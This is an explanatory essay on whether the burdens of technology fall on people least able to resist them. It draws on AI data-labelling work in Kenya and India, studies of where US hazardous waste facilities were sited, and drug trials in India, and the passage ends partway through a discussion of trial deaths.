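# Do the risks and testing burdens of AI fall on the people least able to resist them?

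## What the question means and how it can be tested

Workers in Kenya helped the American company OpenAI make its chatbot, ChatGPT, less toxic. They worked for an outsourcing firm and earned less than two dollars an hour, as Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Users all over the world benefited from unpleasant work done by a small group in one country.

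Companies may have sent this kind of work to Kenya because people there are too politically weak to refuse it or make trouble about it. But wages in Kenya are also far lower than in California, and many Kenyans read English well. Any of these reasons could have decided the choice, and they tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell whether political weakness has a separate effect.

A *burden* is a harm, risk or unpleasant task that comes with making, testing or running a technology. The *host population* is the people who live or work where a company or researcher places the burden. *Political resistance* is their ability to delay a burden, block it or make it more expensive, through votes, protest, courts, regulators or unions. A town that has never held a protest may still have a lot of this ability if its residents could readily go to court and the company knows that. *Displacement*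 is the movement of a burden to another population after the first one resists it. The standard example is toxic waste. Resources' *Protest, Property Rights and Hazardous Waste* points out that blocking a new facility does not make the waste disappear. It has to go somewhere else.

### Four explanations

Researchers have argued for decades about why pollution sources are located where they are. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, reviewed the American studies and sorted the explanations into sociopolitical, economic and discriminatory ones. Studies of medicine and AI also need to consider a fourth kind of explanation, local need or skill.

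The sociopolitical explanation is that companies take the *path of least resistance*. Residents' opposition to a noxious facility brings bad publicity and delay, so companies look for communities where they expect it to be minimal or ineffective. If this is right, companies should place burdens where they expect the weakest opposition, even at some extra expense, and a well-organised poor community should escape burdens that an equally poor but unorganised one receives.

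According to the economic explanation, factories go where land is cheap and roads and workers are close by. Poor people happen to live there too, and politics hardly matters. For *data labelling*, the human work of tagging, ranking or writing the examples from which AI systems learn, the main cost is wages. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* reports that technology companies in India now hire at lower cost in small towns and rural areas. If cost alone decides where the work goes, a rise in wages should move it, and a protest that costs the company nothing should not.

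If discrimination were a cause, the race, caste or nationality of residents would predict where burdens fall even among places with the same costs and political strength. Mohai and Saha stress that this can happen without hatred. A company may build in an area zoned for industry without thinking about race, even though officials drew that zone generations ago around a neighbourhood of people of colour. A company may also treat race as a sign that a community can't fight back, in which case its decision is both discriminatory and the path of least resistance.

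Finally, the host population may really need the technology or have a skill that others lack. A malaria trial requires malaria patients, and a Swahili chatbot requires people who read Swahili. If so, the activity should also appear in places with strong regulators where the disease or language is present, and the hosts should get the product afterwards. But outsiders can be badly wrong about need. In 2014 an American university set out to develop a banana with added beta-carotene to combat vitamin A deficiency in Uganda. Uganda already had unmodified bananas richer in beta-carotene than the planned one, as Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021) recount in *Ethics Dumping*.

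### A firm's sum

Hamilton (1993), in *Politics and Social Costs*, treated resistance as one more item on a company's bill. Neighbours can demand compensation for pollution and can make a location slow and expensive to use, so a company has a selfish reason to think about them in advance. A very simple version of the idea is

expected cost = C + p × L

where C is the cost of operating at a site, p is the chance that opponents block or sue the project, and L is what the company loses if they do. The company picks the site with the lowest total. The figures below are invented.

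| Site | Operating cost (C) | Chance of a block or lawsuit (p) | Loss (L) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% | 10 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 10% | 10 | 10 |

Suppose first that only sites A and B are available. A is cheaper to run, but its neighbours are likely to resist, which adds 6 to the company's expected costs, compared with 1 at B. The company therefore chooses B, even though it costs more to run.

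How much this matters depends on L. The totals for A and B are equal when 10 + 0.6L = 12 + 0.1L, which gives L = 4. If L is lower, the company chooses A despite the protesters. We would therefore expect resistance to matter a lot for a half-built data centre, which cannot move, and less for a labelling contract that a client can shift to another country at little expense.

The calculation does not include the harm itself. Harm counts only to the extent that the people who suffer it can raise p or L. Hamilton concluded that the places with the least political opposition need not be the places where a facility does the least damage. He also noted that communities differ in how much their members care about the environment and in how well they can organise. A low p can therefore mean that the neighbours do not much mind the facility, or that they mind a great deal but can do nothing about it,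 and the company's cost is the same in both cases.

If we add site C, which is both the cheapest and quiet, a company that weighs political risk will choose it, with a total of 10. So will a company that compares only operating costs. An outsider who sees the facility at C can't tell which kind of company built it. Real places often look like C, since cheap land tends to be where people with little money and little political influence live.

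Timing also makes the question harder to test. Mohai and Saha point out that most studies of pollution are snapshots, which compare facilities and residents at a single date. A poor neighbourhood around an incinerator might already have been poor when the incinerator came, or might have become poor afterwards, as people who could afford to leave did and cheap housing drew others in. Similarly, AI work arrangements can themselves make workers less able to resist. Many data workers fall outside national labour law because of subcontracting "designed to externalise risk", according to *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ. These workers may have had ordinary legal protection in their previous jobs.

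### Three tests

**Does the burden move when resistance rises?** Suppose the residents of C organise, raising the chance of a block from 10% to 60% and the total cost at C to 15. A company that counts resistance moves to B, while one that considers only operating costs stays at C, at least until it is blocked. But resistance often changes operating costs too, since a union strong enough to strike will probably also win higher wages. The company's destination helps distinguish the two explanations. If wages alone had raised the operating cost at C to 13, a company considering only operating costs would have moved to A, the cheapest remaining site but the one with the strongest resistance. A move to B, which is more expensive but has less resistance, is much better evidence that the company was avoiding resistance.

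One test is whether weak resistance still predicts where companies put their sites after controlling for cost. This requires many sites and a measure of how likely each community is to organise. Both are available for American waste facilities, where Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, found that the likelihood of collective action explained companies' expansion plans better than prejudice or residents' willingness to pay did. AI companies have far fewer sites, so researchers can usually do no better than compare two places with similar costs and different politics. Even with good data, controlling for cost can hide some of the effect of weak resistance. Wages may be low partly because workers cannot organise, and comparing places with equal wages leaves out that effect.

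Evidence about who was harmed is of little use without evidence about who could have been chosen but was not. If a company passes over a city that is just as cheap but has an active labour court, that suggests it is seeking people who are less able to resist. If it passes over poor and unorganised members of the ethnic majority, discrimination looks more likely. If it also tries the product on its own employees and home customers, both explanations become less likely. When a sponsor justifies a trial by local need, researchers should also check whether the trial includes people with the same need in the sponsor's own country.

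### Ethics dumping

The European Commission coined the term *ethics dumping* in 2014 for research that European organisations carry out elsewhere in ways Europe would not accept. Schroeder and colleagues analysed 28 cases from around the world that met three conditions. First, the project took place in a low- or middle-income country and had at least one partner from a high-income country. Second, the partner's home country would have considered the activity unethical, or would have prohibited or severely restricted it. Third, the activity harmed or exploited participants, local researchers, animals or the environment.

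In The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation*, Schroeder says that ethics dumping requires one setting with strong laws and enforcement and another without them. The Biologist's *What is ethics dumping?* distinguishes researchers who go abroad to avoid the rules, such as a European who experiments on wild-caught primates in Kenya, from researchers who lower their standards because they believe they are helping. Only the first group clearly chooses places where it will meet less resistance. Research funders have since adopted a code of conduct against both practices.

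In *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) apply the term to AI and broaden it considerably. They find ethics dumping where developers build their own values into a system, where guideline writers set out principles too vague to apply, where institutions install AI without examining its ethical implications, and where governments impose rules without regard to local conditions. One of their examples is OpenAI's decision not to release a watermark identifying text written by ChatGPT. Almost 30% of surveyed users had said they would use the product less if it had one, and the decision left everyone else to detect machine-written text.

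Ethics dumping in this wider sense is a fair complaint about who carries responsibility, but it doesn't have to involve crossing a border or applying a double standard. A teacher in Toronto has the same trouble with unmarked AI-written essays as a teacher in Accra. The wider sense therefore cannot help to show whether burdens fall on the politically weak, and the narrower research meaning is more useful here.

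### Deals that both sides want

People affected by ethics dumping have often chosen to take part, although the term suggests victims who would rather have had nothing to do with the project. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old in Chennai, straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes, and companies use such recordings to teach robots housework. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asks in *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), referring to a little over two dollars. Briefly's *In the end, you feel blank* describes the much more distressing job of Monsumi Murmu, another Indian data worker, who views up to 800 videos and images a day so that algorithms can learn to recognise violence and abuse. She too took paid work that she could presumably have turned down.

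Philosophers discuss such cases under the term exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines as taking unfair advantage of someone. An exchange can be unfair even when both sides benefit. A drowning woman who pays a passing boatman $100,000 to rescue her is better off than if she had drowned, but most people would still say that he exploited her. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 account is among the most influential, explained this by defining a fair price as the one the parties would reach in a hypothetical competitive market, with neither side hiding relevant information or profiting from undue pressure on the other. By that standard, a fair wage for a data worker is what several competing employers would have to offer applicants who knew beforehand what they were going to see.

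Wertheimer's critics answer that pressure and unequal knowledge are not always unfair. A person who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and nobody has wronged her. Hillel Steiner thinks it matters where the weakness came from. He considers a wage of two dollars an hour exploitative if it is possible only because somebody unjustly took away the worker's alternatives; otherwise it is merely low. Robert Goodin holds that pressing one's advantage against vulnerable people is wrong however they became vulnerable. To judge the wages in a labelling town, Steiner would therefore have to know the town's history, while Goodin would have to know only its workers' present need.

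A more basic challenge comes from what philosophers call the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that if a company is free not to hire in Chennai, and hiring there benefits both sides, with consent and without harm to third parties, then hiring cannot be worse than staying away. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, but it is hard to say where it fails. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further and argues that in many textbook cases the consent is valid, so the supposed exploiter does nothing wrong. The condition about third parties deserves more attention than it gets in this debate, because AI work may well violate it. If Sriramyachandra's videos help to build a robot that replaces paid domestic workers, the deal harms those workers, who never agreed to it.

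Whether such deals are wrong is a separate question from whether to ban them. People accept them because their other options are worse, and a ban by itself doesn't improve those options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a limit on terms can still help where the stronger party has no competitors. The boatman will probably perform the rescue for less if he is forbidden to charge $100,000. A limit does not help where competition has already left the stronger party no room to offer better terms. Labelling contracts may be close to this second situation, since a client who finds the new terms too expensive in one country can move the work to another. Allen Wood proposes instead giving resources to vulnerable people so that they can refuse such deals.

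### The trouble with "Global South"

Much writing describes the host population as the "Global South", a label for more than 70 countries in Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners about the phrase. One said that China and India are global powers whose bargaining position is very different from that of Ghana or Zimbabwe. A South African participant said her country is pushed around by the European Union, the United States and China, though China presents itself as a fellow member of the South. The label also hides differences within countries. A Black Brazilian participant said that lower castes in India are often closer in experience to Black Brazilians than either group is to the white elite of São Paulo.

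The interviewees all spoke English and were mostly highly educated, and 18 of the 20 had used the phrase in their own public writing, several of them because funders and reviewers expect it. Their objection still bears on the three tests, because political resistance depends on people who can vote, sue or strike together, and "the Global South" is not such a group. Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) recommends naming particular regions, communities and power structures instead. Here, that means naming the district, the workforce or the patient group. It also means looking in rich countries, where some neighbourhoods have less power over what a company builds next door than the government of India has over what it builds in Chennai.

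## Hazardous waste sites in the United States

In 1978 contractors for a transformer company secretly sprayed waste oil along some 240 miles of North Carolina roads. The oil contained PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, and the state had to dig up the soil and bury it. It chose to build the landfill in Warren County, a poor and mostly Black county near the Virginia border. When the trucks began to arrive in 1982, residents and civil rights activists blocked the road. The police made more than 500 arrests, and the state filled the landfill despite the protests.

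The residents of Warren County went to court and protested in the road, but they could neither stop the landfill nor make it expensive enough for the state to go elsewhere. Their efforts did lead others to study where waste sites were placed. In 1987 the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice published the first national comparison of waste facilities with the people living around them. Race predicted the location of facilities better than household income, home values or the amount of hazardous waste that industry generated.

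That comparison covered a single point in time, so it couldn't show whether the facilities or the residents came first. It also couldn't show what the people who picked the sites were thinking. An unusually frank document from California addresses the second question.

### The Cerrell report

In 1984 the California Waste Management Board wanted the state to burn more of its household rubbish for energy. Cities and companies had planned 43 sizeable plants, and local opposition was the biggest obstacle. The board paid Cerrell Associates, a Los Angeles consulting firm, to find out who opposed such plants and who didn't. According to the campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, the public learned of the firm's report about three years later, from the Los Angeles Times. Energy Justice Network's *Cerrell Associates' Environmental Discrimination* reprints the report with a preface in which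 campaigners call it the "Master Plan" for choosing sites.

The consultants sent questionnaires to officials and planners, interviewed engineers and sales representatives, and read surveys about other unpopular facilities. They concluded that the most likely opponents are young or middle-aged, college-educated and liberal. The people least likely to object are older, have at most a high school education and favour free markets. Every class resents having such a plant nearby, but the middle and upper classes "possess better resources to effectuate their opposition". The consultants therefore advised developers to choose sites with no middle- or upper-class neighbourhoods within five miles.

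That advice explicitly recommends the path of least resistance, but other parts of the report fit the idea less well. Race is not among the site-selection criteria. The consultants considered low income an unreliable sign that people would give in, and warned developers to expect opposition in poor areas too. Their preferred location was a heavy industrial zone with hardly any homes or shops. A plant there meets little opposition partly because it affects few people, which is not unfair.

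The Clovis Unified School District planned a small waste burner identical to one that a hospital was already running a few blocks away. The hospital had met no opposition. The district, whose board is elected, dropped its plan early, before anyone objected, largely because it expected the community to react badly.

It is harder to tell whether anybody followed the advice. Energy Justice Network believes that the report circulated widely among regulators and waste companies, and says that only three of the 43 plants ever opened, all in communities of colour. Three plants are too few to establish a pattern, and the failure of the other 40 suggests that compliant communities were hard to find. The report is good evidence that officials thought about resistance and paid for advice on it, but data on many sites are needed to show whether facilities generally ended up where people were less able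 to resist.

### Three kilometres around 319 facilities

Mohai and Saha published a national study in 2015 alongside their review of the rival theories. They started with 413 commercial facilities that had permits to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste in 1999. Opening dates before 1966 were unreliable, so they kept the 319 facilities that had opened between 1966 and 1995 and sorted them into six five-year groups. They drew a circle with a 3 km radius around each facility and used the census nearest to its opening date to estimate who had lived inside the circle.

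Earlier national studies compared the census tracts that contained a facility with all other tracts. (A tract is a statistical area that usually holds a few thousand people.) However, 71% of the facilities are within half a mile of a tract boundary. If an incinerator stands on one side of a boundary road and a Hispanic neighbourhood on the other, this method counts the neighbourhood's residents as living without a facility, which raises the Hispanic share of the comparison group. Tracts also vary enormously in size. The largest one with a facility covers 7,521 square miles, and the method counts even people at its far end as living near the facility. Both errors tend to hide differences between the people who live near facilities and everyone else.

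The circle method counts a quarter of a tract's residents as neighbours if a quarter of the tract's area lies inside the circle. This assumes that people live evenly spread over a tract, which is roughly true in the countryside and closer to true in cities. Mohai and Saha ran both methods on the same facilities. The tract method showed virtually no disparity, while the circle method showed a lower white share of the population near the facilities than elsewhere in all six groups, at or near the time of opening.

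White residents had also been moving out of the neighbourhoods, and Hispanic and Asian residents moving in, before the facilities came, in some of the groups for a decade or two. The number of Black residents changed little. The racial gap kept widening after a facility opened, but this mostly continued the earlier trend. Mohai said in the University of Michigan's *Targeting minority, low-income neighborhoods for hazardous waste sites* that "neighborhood transition may serve to attract noxious facilities."

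Mohai and Saha suggest that turnover weakens a neighbourhood politically, because friends and community leaders leave and local organisations decline. This is plausible, but they had no data on organisations or protests. A place that better-off people are leaving may also have falling prices and empty lots, which would attract a company that cared only about cost.

Other researchers think more happens after a facility opens. Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2012), in *Meeting Urban Housing Needs*, argue that the evidence on later moves looks mixed because the usual statistical models are bad at detecting them. Their models of Los Angeles County indicate that white residents are more likely than others to leave the area around a polluting plant and less likely to move into it. Pais and colleagues (2014), whose work Mohai and Saha review, followed individual American households from 1991 to 2007.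 White households that moved frequently tended to end up in less and less polluted tracts, and Black households that moved frequently in more and more polluted ones, even when the researchers controlled for socioeconomic differences. Both studies concern industrial pollution generally, so they do not directly contradict the finding about waste facilities, but they show how a burden can fall on people with fewer choices even if no company singled them out.

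### What survives the controls

Cheap land could still explain the pattern in the circles. To check, Mohai and Saha used logistic regression, which estimates how several features of a place jointly affect the chance of an event:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that at least half of a tract's area ends up within 3 km of a new facility. Each x is a feature of the tract, such as its Hispanic share or average property value, and each b is that feature's weight in the regression. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds.

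For facilities that opened between 1981 and 1985, the weight on the Hispanic share is 2.004 in the model with all the controls. The share runs from 0 to 1, so ten more percentage points multiply the odds of getting a facility nearby by e^0.2004, or about 1.22. A tract with a 1% chance would then have a chance of about 1.2%. That difference is modest, but a tract that is half Hispanic has about 2.7 times the odds of an otherwise identical tract with no Hispanic residents. Ten more percentage points have about the same effect as a $9,000 drop in average property value.

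The table below uses the same conversion for every period. It shows how the odds change when each group's share rises by ten percentage points and property values, education and occupations stay the same. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Facilities opened | Number | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 26 | × 0.87 | × 1.12 | no data |
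| 1971–1975 | 55 | × 0.95 | (× 1.03) | no data |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | × 1.08 | × 1.20 | × 1.35 |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | × 1.21 | × 1.22 | (× 1.21) |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | (× 1.03) | × 1.18 | × 1.43 |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | (× 0.97) | (× 0.72) | × 1.45 |

Mohai and Saha conclude that race predicted new facilities in nearly all the periods, independently of property values. This holds in that at least one racial group faced higher odds in five of the six periods, but no group faced higher odds throughout. In 1966 to 1970, tracts with a larger Black share of residents were more likely to get a facility before the controls were added, but less likely than otherwise similar tracts afterward. The same reversal occurs in 1971 to 1975, when no racial group has significantly higher odds. The last period has only 24 facilities and a mixed result.

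The model does not measure political power directly. Mohai and Saha use the share of professionals and managers as a proxy, and tracts with more of them had significantly lower odds of receiving a site in four of the six periods. Professionals and managers know how to petition regulators, but they also tend to live away from freight yards, and the model does not control for railways or industrial zoning. Property values also fit the political explanation poorly. They made no detectable difference before 1981 but a significant one afterwards, when growing public opposition should have made politics matter more. This may be because house prices reflect residents' ability to afford lawyers as well as the cost of land.

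The sample includes only facilities that were still operating in 1999. If organised neighbourhoods had shut theirs down, the remaining facilities would be concentrated in unorganised neighbourhoods even if companies had ignored resistance when choosing where to build. A single facility can also put several adjoining tracts in the "yes" group. Those tracts reflect one company's decision, so the results may be less statistically significant than they appear.

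### Michigan before and after Love Canal

If companies choose sites to avoid resistance, disparities should appear only after people start resisting. Saha and Mohai (2005), in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, tested this in Michigan. Before 1970, hardly anyone objected to hazardous waste facilities, and local officials approved them much as they approved any other factory. Opposition to waste sites grew during the 1970s, and grew much faster after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls built on buried chemical waste, became national news at the end of the decade.

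Saha and Mohai compared people living within one mile of the 23 commercial facilities operating in Michigan in 1989 with people elsewhere in the same metropolitan areas and counties. They left out the state's remote regions because no company would have considered building there and including them would have exaggerated the racial gap. The figures below come from the census at the start of each decade.

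| Facilities opened | Number | Nonwhite within a mile | Nonwhite elsewhere | Family income compared with elsewhere | Home values compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2 | under 1% | 12% | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| 1960s | 5 | about 1% | 14% | 4% lower | 10% lower |
| 1970s | 8 | 46% | 16% | 23% lower | 37% lower |
| 1980s | 8 | 53% | 22% | 38% lower | 52% lower |

The early facilities went to white neighbourhoods with steady jobs and growing numbers of homes. The later ones went to poorer and much less white neighbourhoods, as the theory predicts. Saha and Mohai also predicted that the gaps would be wider in the 1980s than in the 1970s. The economic gaps did widen, but the racial gap narrowed slightly. The nonwhite share in neighbourhoods that received facilities went from 2.9 times the share elsewhere to 2.4 times.

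New laws may have helped steer facilities towards poorer people. From 1979, Michigan's state government, rather than towns, decided on hazardous waste permits, and it could override local objections. The public had 45 days to comment, but only after officials had drafted the permit. Opponents could still use appeals and lawsuits to delay a project until the company gave up, but this required lawyers and engineers that, for the most part, only affluent communities could afford.

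Detroit's decline is another possible explanation. Factories closed and white residents left during the same decades, and five of the eight facilities that opened in the 1980s were in the city. The neighbourhoods around the eight lost 24% of their homes in ten years. A company looking for cheap industrial land would also have gone there, and a city short of investment might well have invited it. Saha and Mohai could not separate the two explanations because they had only 23 facilities and no measure of opposition at each site.

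According to Mohai and Saha's review, a study of Los Angeles County by Pastor and colleagues (2001) found that new hazardous waste facilities tended to go to areas where one minority group was replacing another, even when the total minority share stayed the same. A company that only wanted to put waste near minorities would have had no reason to favour those areas. Neighbours who had only recently met, and perhaps did not share a language, would have found it harder to organise. Rents may also have differed, so the pattern suggests, but does not prove, that facilities went where residents were less able to resist them.

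### Voter turnout and expansion plans

Opposition eventually made it very hard to open new sites anywhere. *Hazardous Waste Wars*, a law review article from the early 1990s, counts 21 commercial hazardous waste landfills in the country and reports that no new one had opened in ten years. Of the landfilled waste, 27% left the state that produced it. Communities that kept a landfill out therefore left more waste for those that already had one.

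Plans to expand existing facilities are therefore a good place to look for the effect of resistance. Hamilton studied commercial hazardous waste companies' plans for 1987 to 1992. In zip codes where the companies planned to add capacity, 25% of residents on average were nonwhite, compared with 18% where they planned no net increase. The factor that best explained the companies' choices was how likely residents were to act together, which Hamilton measured by voter turnout.

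Hamilton's approach has two advantages over studies of new sites. A company that is expanding already has land and knows its neighbours, so land prices should affect its decision less. Its plans also show what it wanted before anyone had a chance to block it, whereas a list of finished facilities reflects both companies' choices and the results of local opposition.

Turnout is still an indirect measure, because people can vote in every election and never attend a permit hearing. Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) defend its use at the state level, arguing that less powerful people are less likely to vote and also have less influence by other means, such as campaign donations. Turnout may also matter to officials, since *Environmental Justice* (2014) reports that plants in counties with higher turnout face more regulatory activity. Companies may therefore have been avoiding attentive regulators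 as much as angry neighbours. Either would count as political resistance, but the remedies would be different.

### The case for ordinary costs

In a 1997 national study of hazardous waste facilities, however, Vicki Been and Francis Gupta found no significant evidence that the percentage of Black residents in a census tract affected its chance of getting a facility in the 1970s, 1980s or early 1990s. They found some evidence that facilities went to disproportionately Hispanic tracts in the 1970s. Poorer tracts were less likely to get a facility. Been and Gupta also found little sign that facilities caused the population to change after they opened.

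Mohai and Saha reply that Been and Gupta compared whole tracts, the method that hides disparities. This explains well why Been and Gupta found no effect of race, but it explains their finding on poverty less well, because blurred data usually shrink an effect rather than reverse it. A more natural reading is that waste companies want to be near factories, which the poorest places often lack. Similarly, when Oakes and colleagues (1996) compared tracts that had facilities with other tracts where many people worked in industry, they saw no sign that companies had singled out minority or poor communities.

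Ann Wolverton, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), tested the role of costs more directly in 2009. She matched polluting plants to the characteristics of their communities when they opened, and included land and labour costs and distance from a railway. These factors helped to explain the plants' locations, but race did not. Poverty, where it had any effect, seemed to keep plants away. Most of the plants she studied were manufacturers, which need more workers than a landfill does and can offer a town jobs in return. We should therefore expect costs to matter more, and opposition less, than they do for waste sites.

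Together, the studies suggest that costs determine which industrial districts a company considers, and that expected resistance influences its choice among them. Hamilton's work on expansions is the best evidence for the influence of expected resistance. The evidence for race as a separate cause is weaker, since it depends on the period, the group and how researchers draw neighbourhood boundaries.

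### Complaints, an executive order and a state law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. That includes the state agencies that issue waste permits and air permits, such as those that AI data centres need for their gas turbines. The EPA's rules under the act also cover decisions that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintentional, and residents can complain to the EPA.

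The EPA has been extremely slow to respond to complaints. In 1992 residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about how the state had handled the permit for a wood-burning power station. The agency concluded in January 2017 that state officials had treated Black residents unfairly in the hearings. By then the plant had been running for about two decades.

In 2001 the courts briefly looked like a faster route. Residents of a mostly Black and Hispanic part of Camden, New Jersey, which already had a rubbish incinerator and a sewage works, persuaded a federal judge to stop a cement plant because of its discriminatory effect. Five days later the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case, *Alexander v. Sandoval*, that private citizens cannot sue to enforce rules against discriminatory effects. An appeals court lifted the order, and the plant opened. Since *Sandoval*, residents who sue under Title VI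 have had to prove that officials intended to discriminate, which is very difficult when a company can point to cheap land and existing industrial zoning.

President Clinton's executive order of February 1994 directed federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm from their programmes to minority and low-income communities. Agencies began to study such effects when they reviewed projects, but the order gave nobody a right to sue and did not require an agency to refuse anything. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Because a later president can revoke an executive order, the protection it offers is least dependable for people who have little influence over that president.

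New Jersey passed a stronger law in 2020. It applies to neighbourhoods where at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents belong to minorities, or at least 40% of households have limited English. A company that wants to put an incinerator, a landfill or another listed facility there must assess both the existing pollution and what the facility would add. If the total would be worse than in other communities, the state must refuse a new facility unless it serves a compelling public interest. For an existing facility that wants to expand or renew its permit, the state can only impose conditions.

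New Jersey's law, unlike any complaint procedure, protects people whether or not they can organise. But its detailed rules took effect only in 2023, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. It is weakest on expansions, and Hamilton found that companies responded to political weakness when choosing where to expand. It also doesn't apply in Pennsylvania, where a company can apply if New Jersey turns it down.

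## Drug trials in India before and after the 2013 reforms

Drug companies can choose from many more locations than waste companies, because they can test a new medicine in almost any country with patients and good hospitals. After 2005, many of them chose to run trials in India.

Researchers usually test a drug in phases. In phase I they give it to a small number of people, mainly to see whether it is safe enough to continue. In phase II they look for signs that it works, and in phase III they compare it with another treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. The *sponsor* starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, and doctors called *investigators* run it at each hospital. Participants risk side effects and may receive a treatment that doesn't work, but they may also get better care than they could otherwise afford. People who live beside a landfill get no comparable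 benefit, so it is less obvious that trial participants would rather do without the trial.

### Why sponsors came

According to *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* (Sariola, Jeffery and colleagues, 2018), India brought its patent law into line with a World Trade Organization agreement in 2005, so foreign companies could test new drugs there without fear that local firms would copy them. That year it also matched its drug rules to international guidelines and opened the country to global phase II and III trials. The government hoped to earn foreign exchange and to help Indian companies move from copying medicines to inventing them.

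Promoters of the industry advertised low salaries, English-speaking staff and a large pool of possible participants. Sponsors could also get to know influential doctors, which would help them sell the drug later. Sivanandan, Jain and colleagues (2019), who describe their own trial in *Issues, challenges, and the way forward in conducting clinical trials among neonates*, add that many Indian patients had never taken medicine for their condition and that hospitals could recruit them quickly. They also say that the regulator approved trials quickly and supervised them poorly.

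Weak oversight makes patients less able to resist, because people can resist through a regulator as well as through protest. An Indian parliamentary committee found that the national drug regulator was understaffed and enforced its rules badly, and it accused the regulator of "collusion" with sponsors, according to *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns*. Low salaries, English and patent protection also attract sponsors, but they have nothing to do with whether patients can resist, since sponsors would value them just as much in a country with a strict regulator.

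Untreated patients are harder to classify. Researchers have a scientific reason to want them, because earlier medicines can make the results harder to interpret. But many people in India are untreated because they cannot get or afford care. A doctor and activist told Sariola and colleagues that for most people "clinical trials offer them the only way in which they can access treatment." Someone in that position who refuses a trial goes without treatment. The sponsor benefits from this lack of alternatives even if it came to India only for the lower salaries.

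Other evidence suggests that weak oversight was not India's main attraction for sponsors. Fernandes and Bhatt (2010), in *Indian clinical research industry*, counted the trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Between 2005 and 2009, the yearly number rose from 137 to 246 in India, from 119 to 316 in China and from 114 to 397 in South Korea. The number grew fastest in South Korea, which was already a rich country with national health insurance. Within India, 90% of the investigators known to the American drug regulator worked in 20 cities, led by Bengaluru, Mumbai and Hyderabad. Sponsors evidently went to places with large hospitals, although those hospitals treat many poor people.

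Phase I trials, the earliest tests, when researchers know least about a drug's dangers, mostly took place outside India. *Increasing early phase clinical trials capacity in India* counts 22,543 of them in the United States between 1999 and 2022 and 2,260 in India. This is some evidence against the idea that companies sent their most dangerous experiments to India, but it is weaker than it looks, because the 2005 changes had encouraged foreign sponsors to run the later phases there.

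### The vaccine study and the petitions

In 2009 and 2010 PATH, an American non-profit organisation, and the Indian Council of Medical Research gave girls in two states a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Accounts differ over whether this was a trial or a demonstration project. The girls were 9 to 15 years old, and many lived in hostels away from their parents, which put them among the people least able to refuse. Sariola and colleagues report that hostel wardens consented on behalf of whole groups.

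Four of the girls died, and the government suspended the project in April 2010. Three scientists from a leading public hospital later concluded that the deaths were due to poisoning, drowning and fever and were unrelated to the vaccine, according to Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026) in *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*. The press reports that blamed the vaccine were therefore wrong, although the activists were right about consent.

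The suspension also did harm. *Building Demand for Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination in India* explains that it stopped a separate vaccine trial by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which the researchers had to turn into a study that only followed the girls who had already taken part. HPV vaccination became a low priority for the government. By 2024 fewer than 1% of Indian girls had received a dose, in a country with 23% of the world's cervical cancer deaths. A national programme began only in February 2026. The scare was not the only cause of the delay, since India had no vaccine of its own until 2022, but Ellingson and colleagues regard it as the reason the country did not recommend the vaccine for general use.

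Other scandals had clearer victims. Between 2004 and 2008, researchers enrolled patients at a Bhopal hospital that served survivors of the city's 1984 gas disaster. Many did not know they were in a trial. In the surrounding state of Madhya Pradesh, the health rights group Swasthya Adhikar Manch documented investigators enrolling people without proper consent and sponsors failing to compensate the injured adequately. It petitioned the Supreme Court in 2012. *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016) says that the group also asked for an investigation of about 400 trials from the previous five years. Women's health groups filed another petition over the HPV vaccine.

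Indian law lets organisations bring such cases in the public interest, so the patients did not need to organise or hire lawyers. The campaigners Sariola and colleagues interviewed were mostly doctors and public health researchers. Several ran trials themselves, and they wanted better rules, not a ban. Sariola and colleagues think this helped them, because officials and companies could not dismiss them as enemies of science. A sponsor that looked only at the patients would have badly underestimated the resistance it would face.

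In January 2013 the court ordered the health ministry's most senior civil servant to supervise trials of new substances. Later that year it briefly halted new approvals, and in October it told the government to make investigators record every participant's consent.

### Counting the deaths

Documents before the court showed that 2,868 people died during trials between 2005 and 2012 and that only 82 of the cases led to compensation, as Chingarande and Moodley (2018) report in *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*. The total includes deaths during trials whether or not the trials caused them, so these figures don't show that sponsors paid for only 3% of the deaths they caused.

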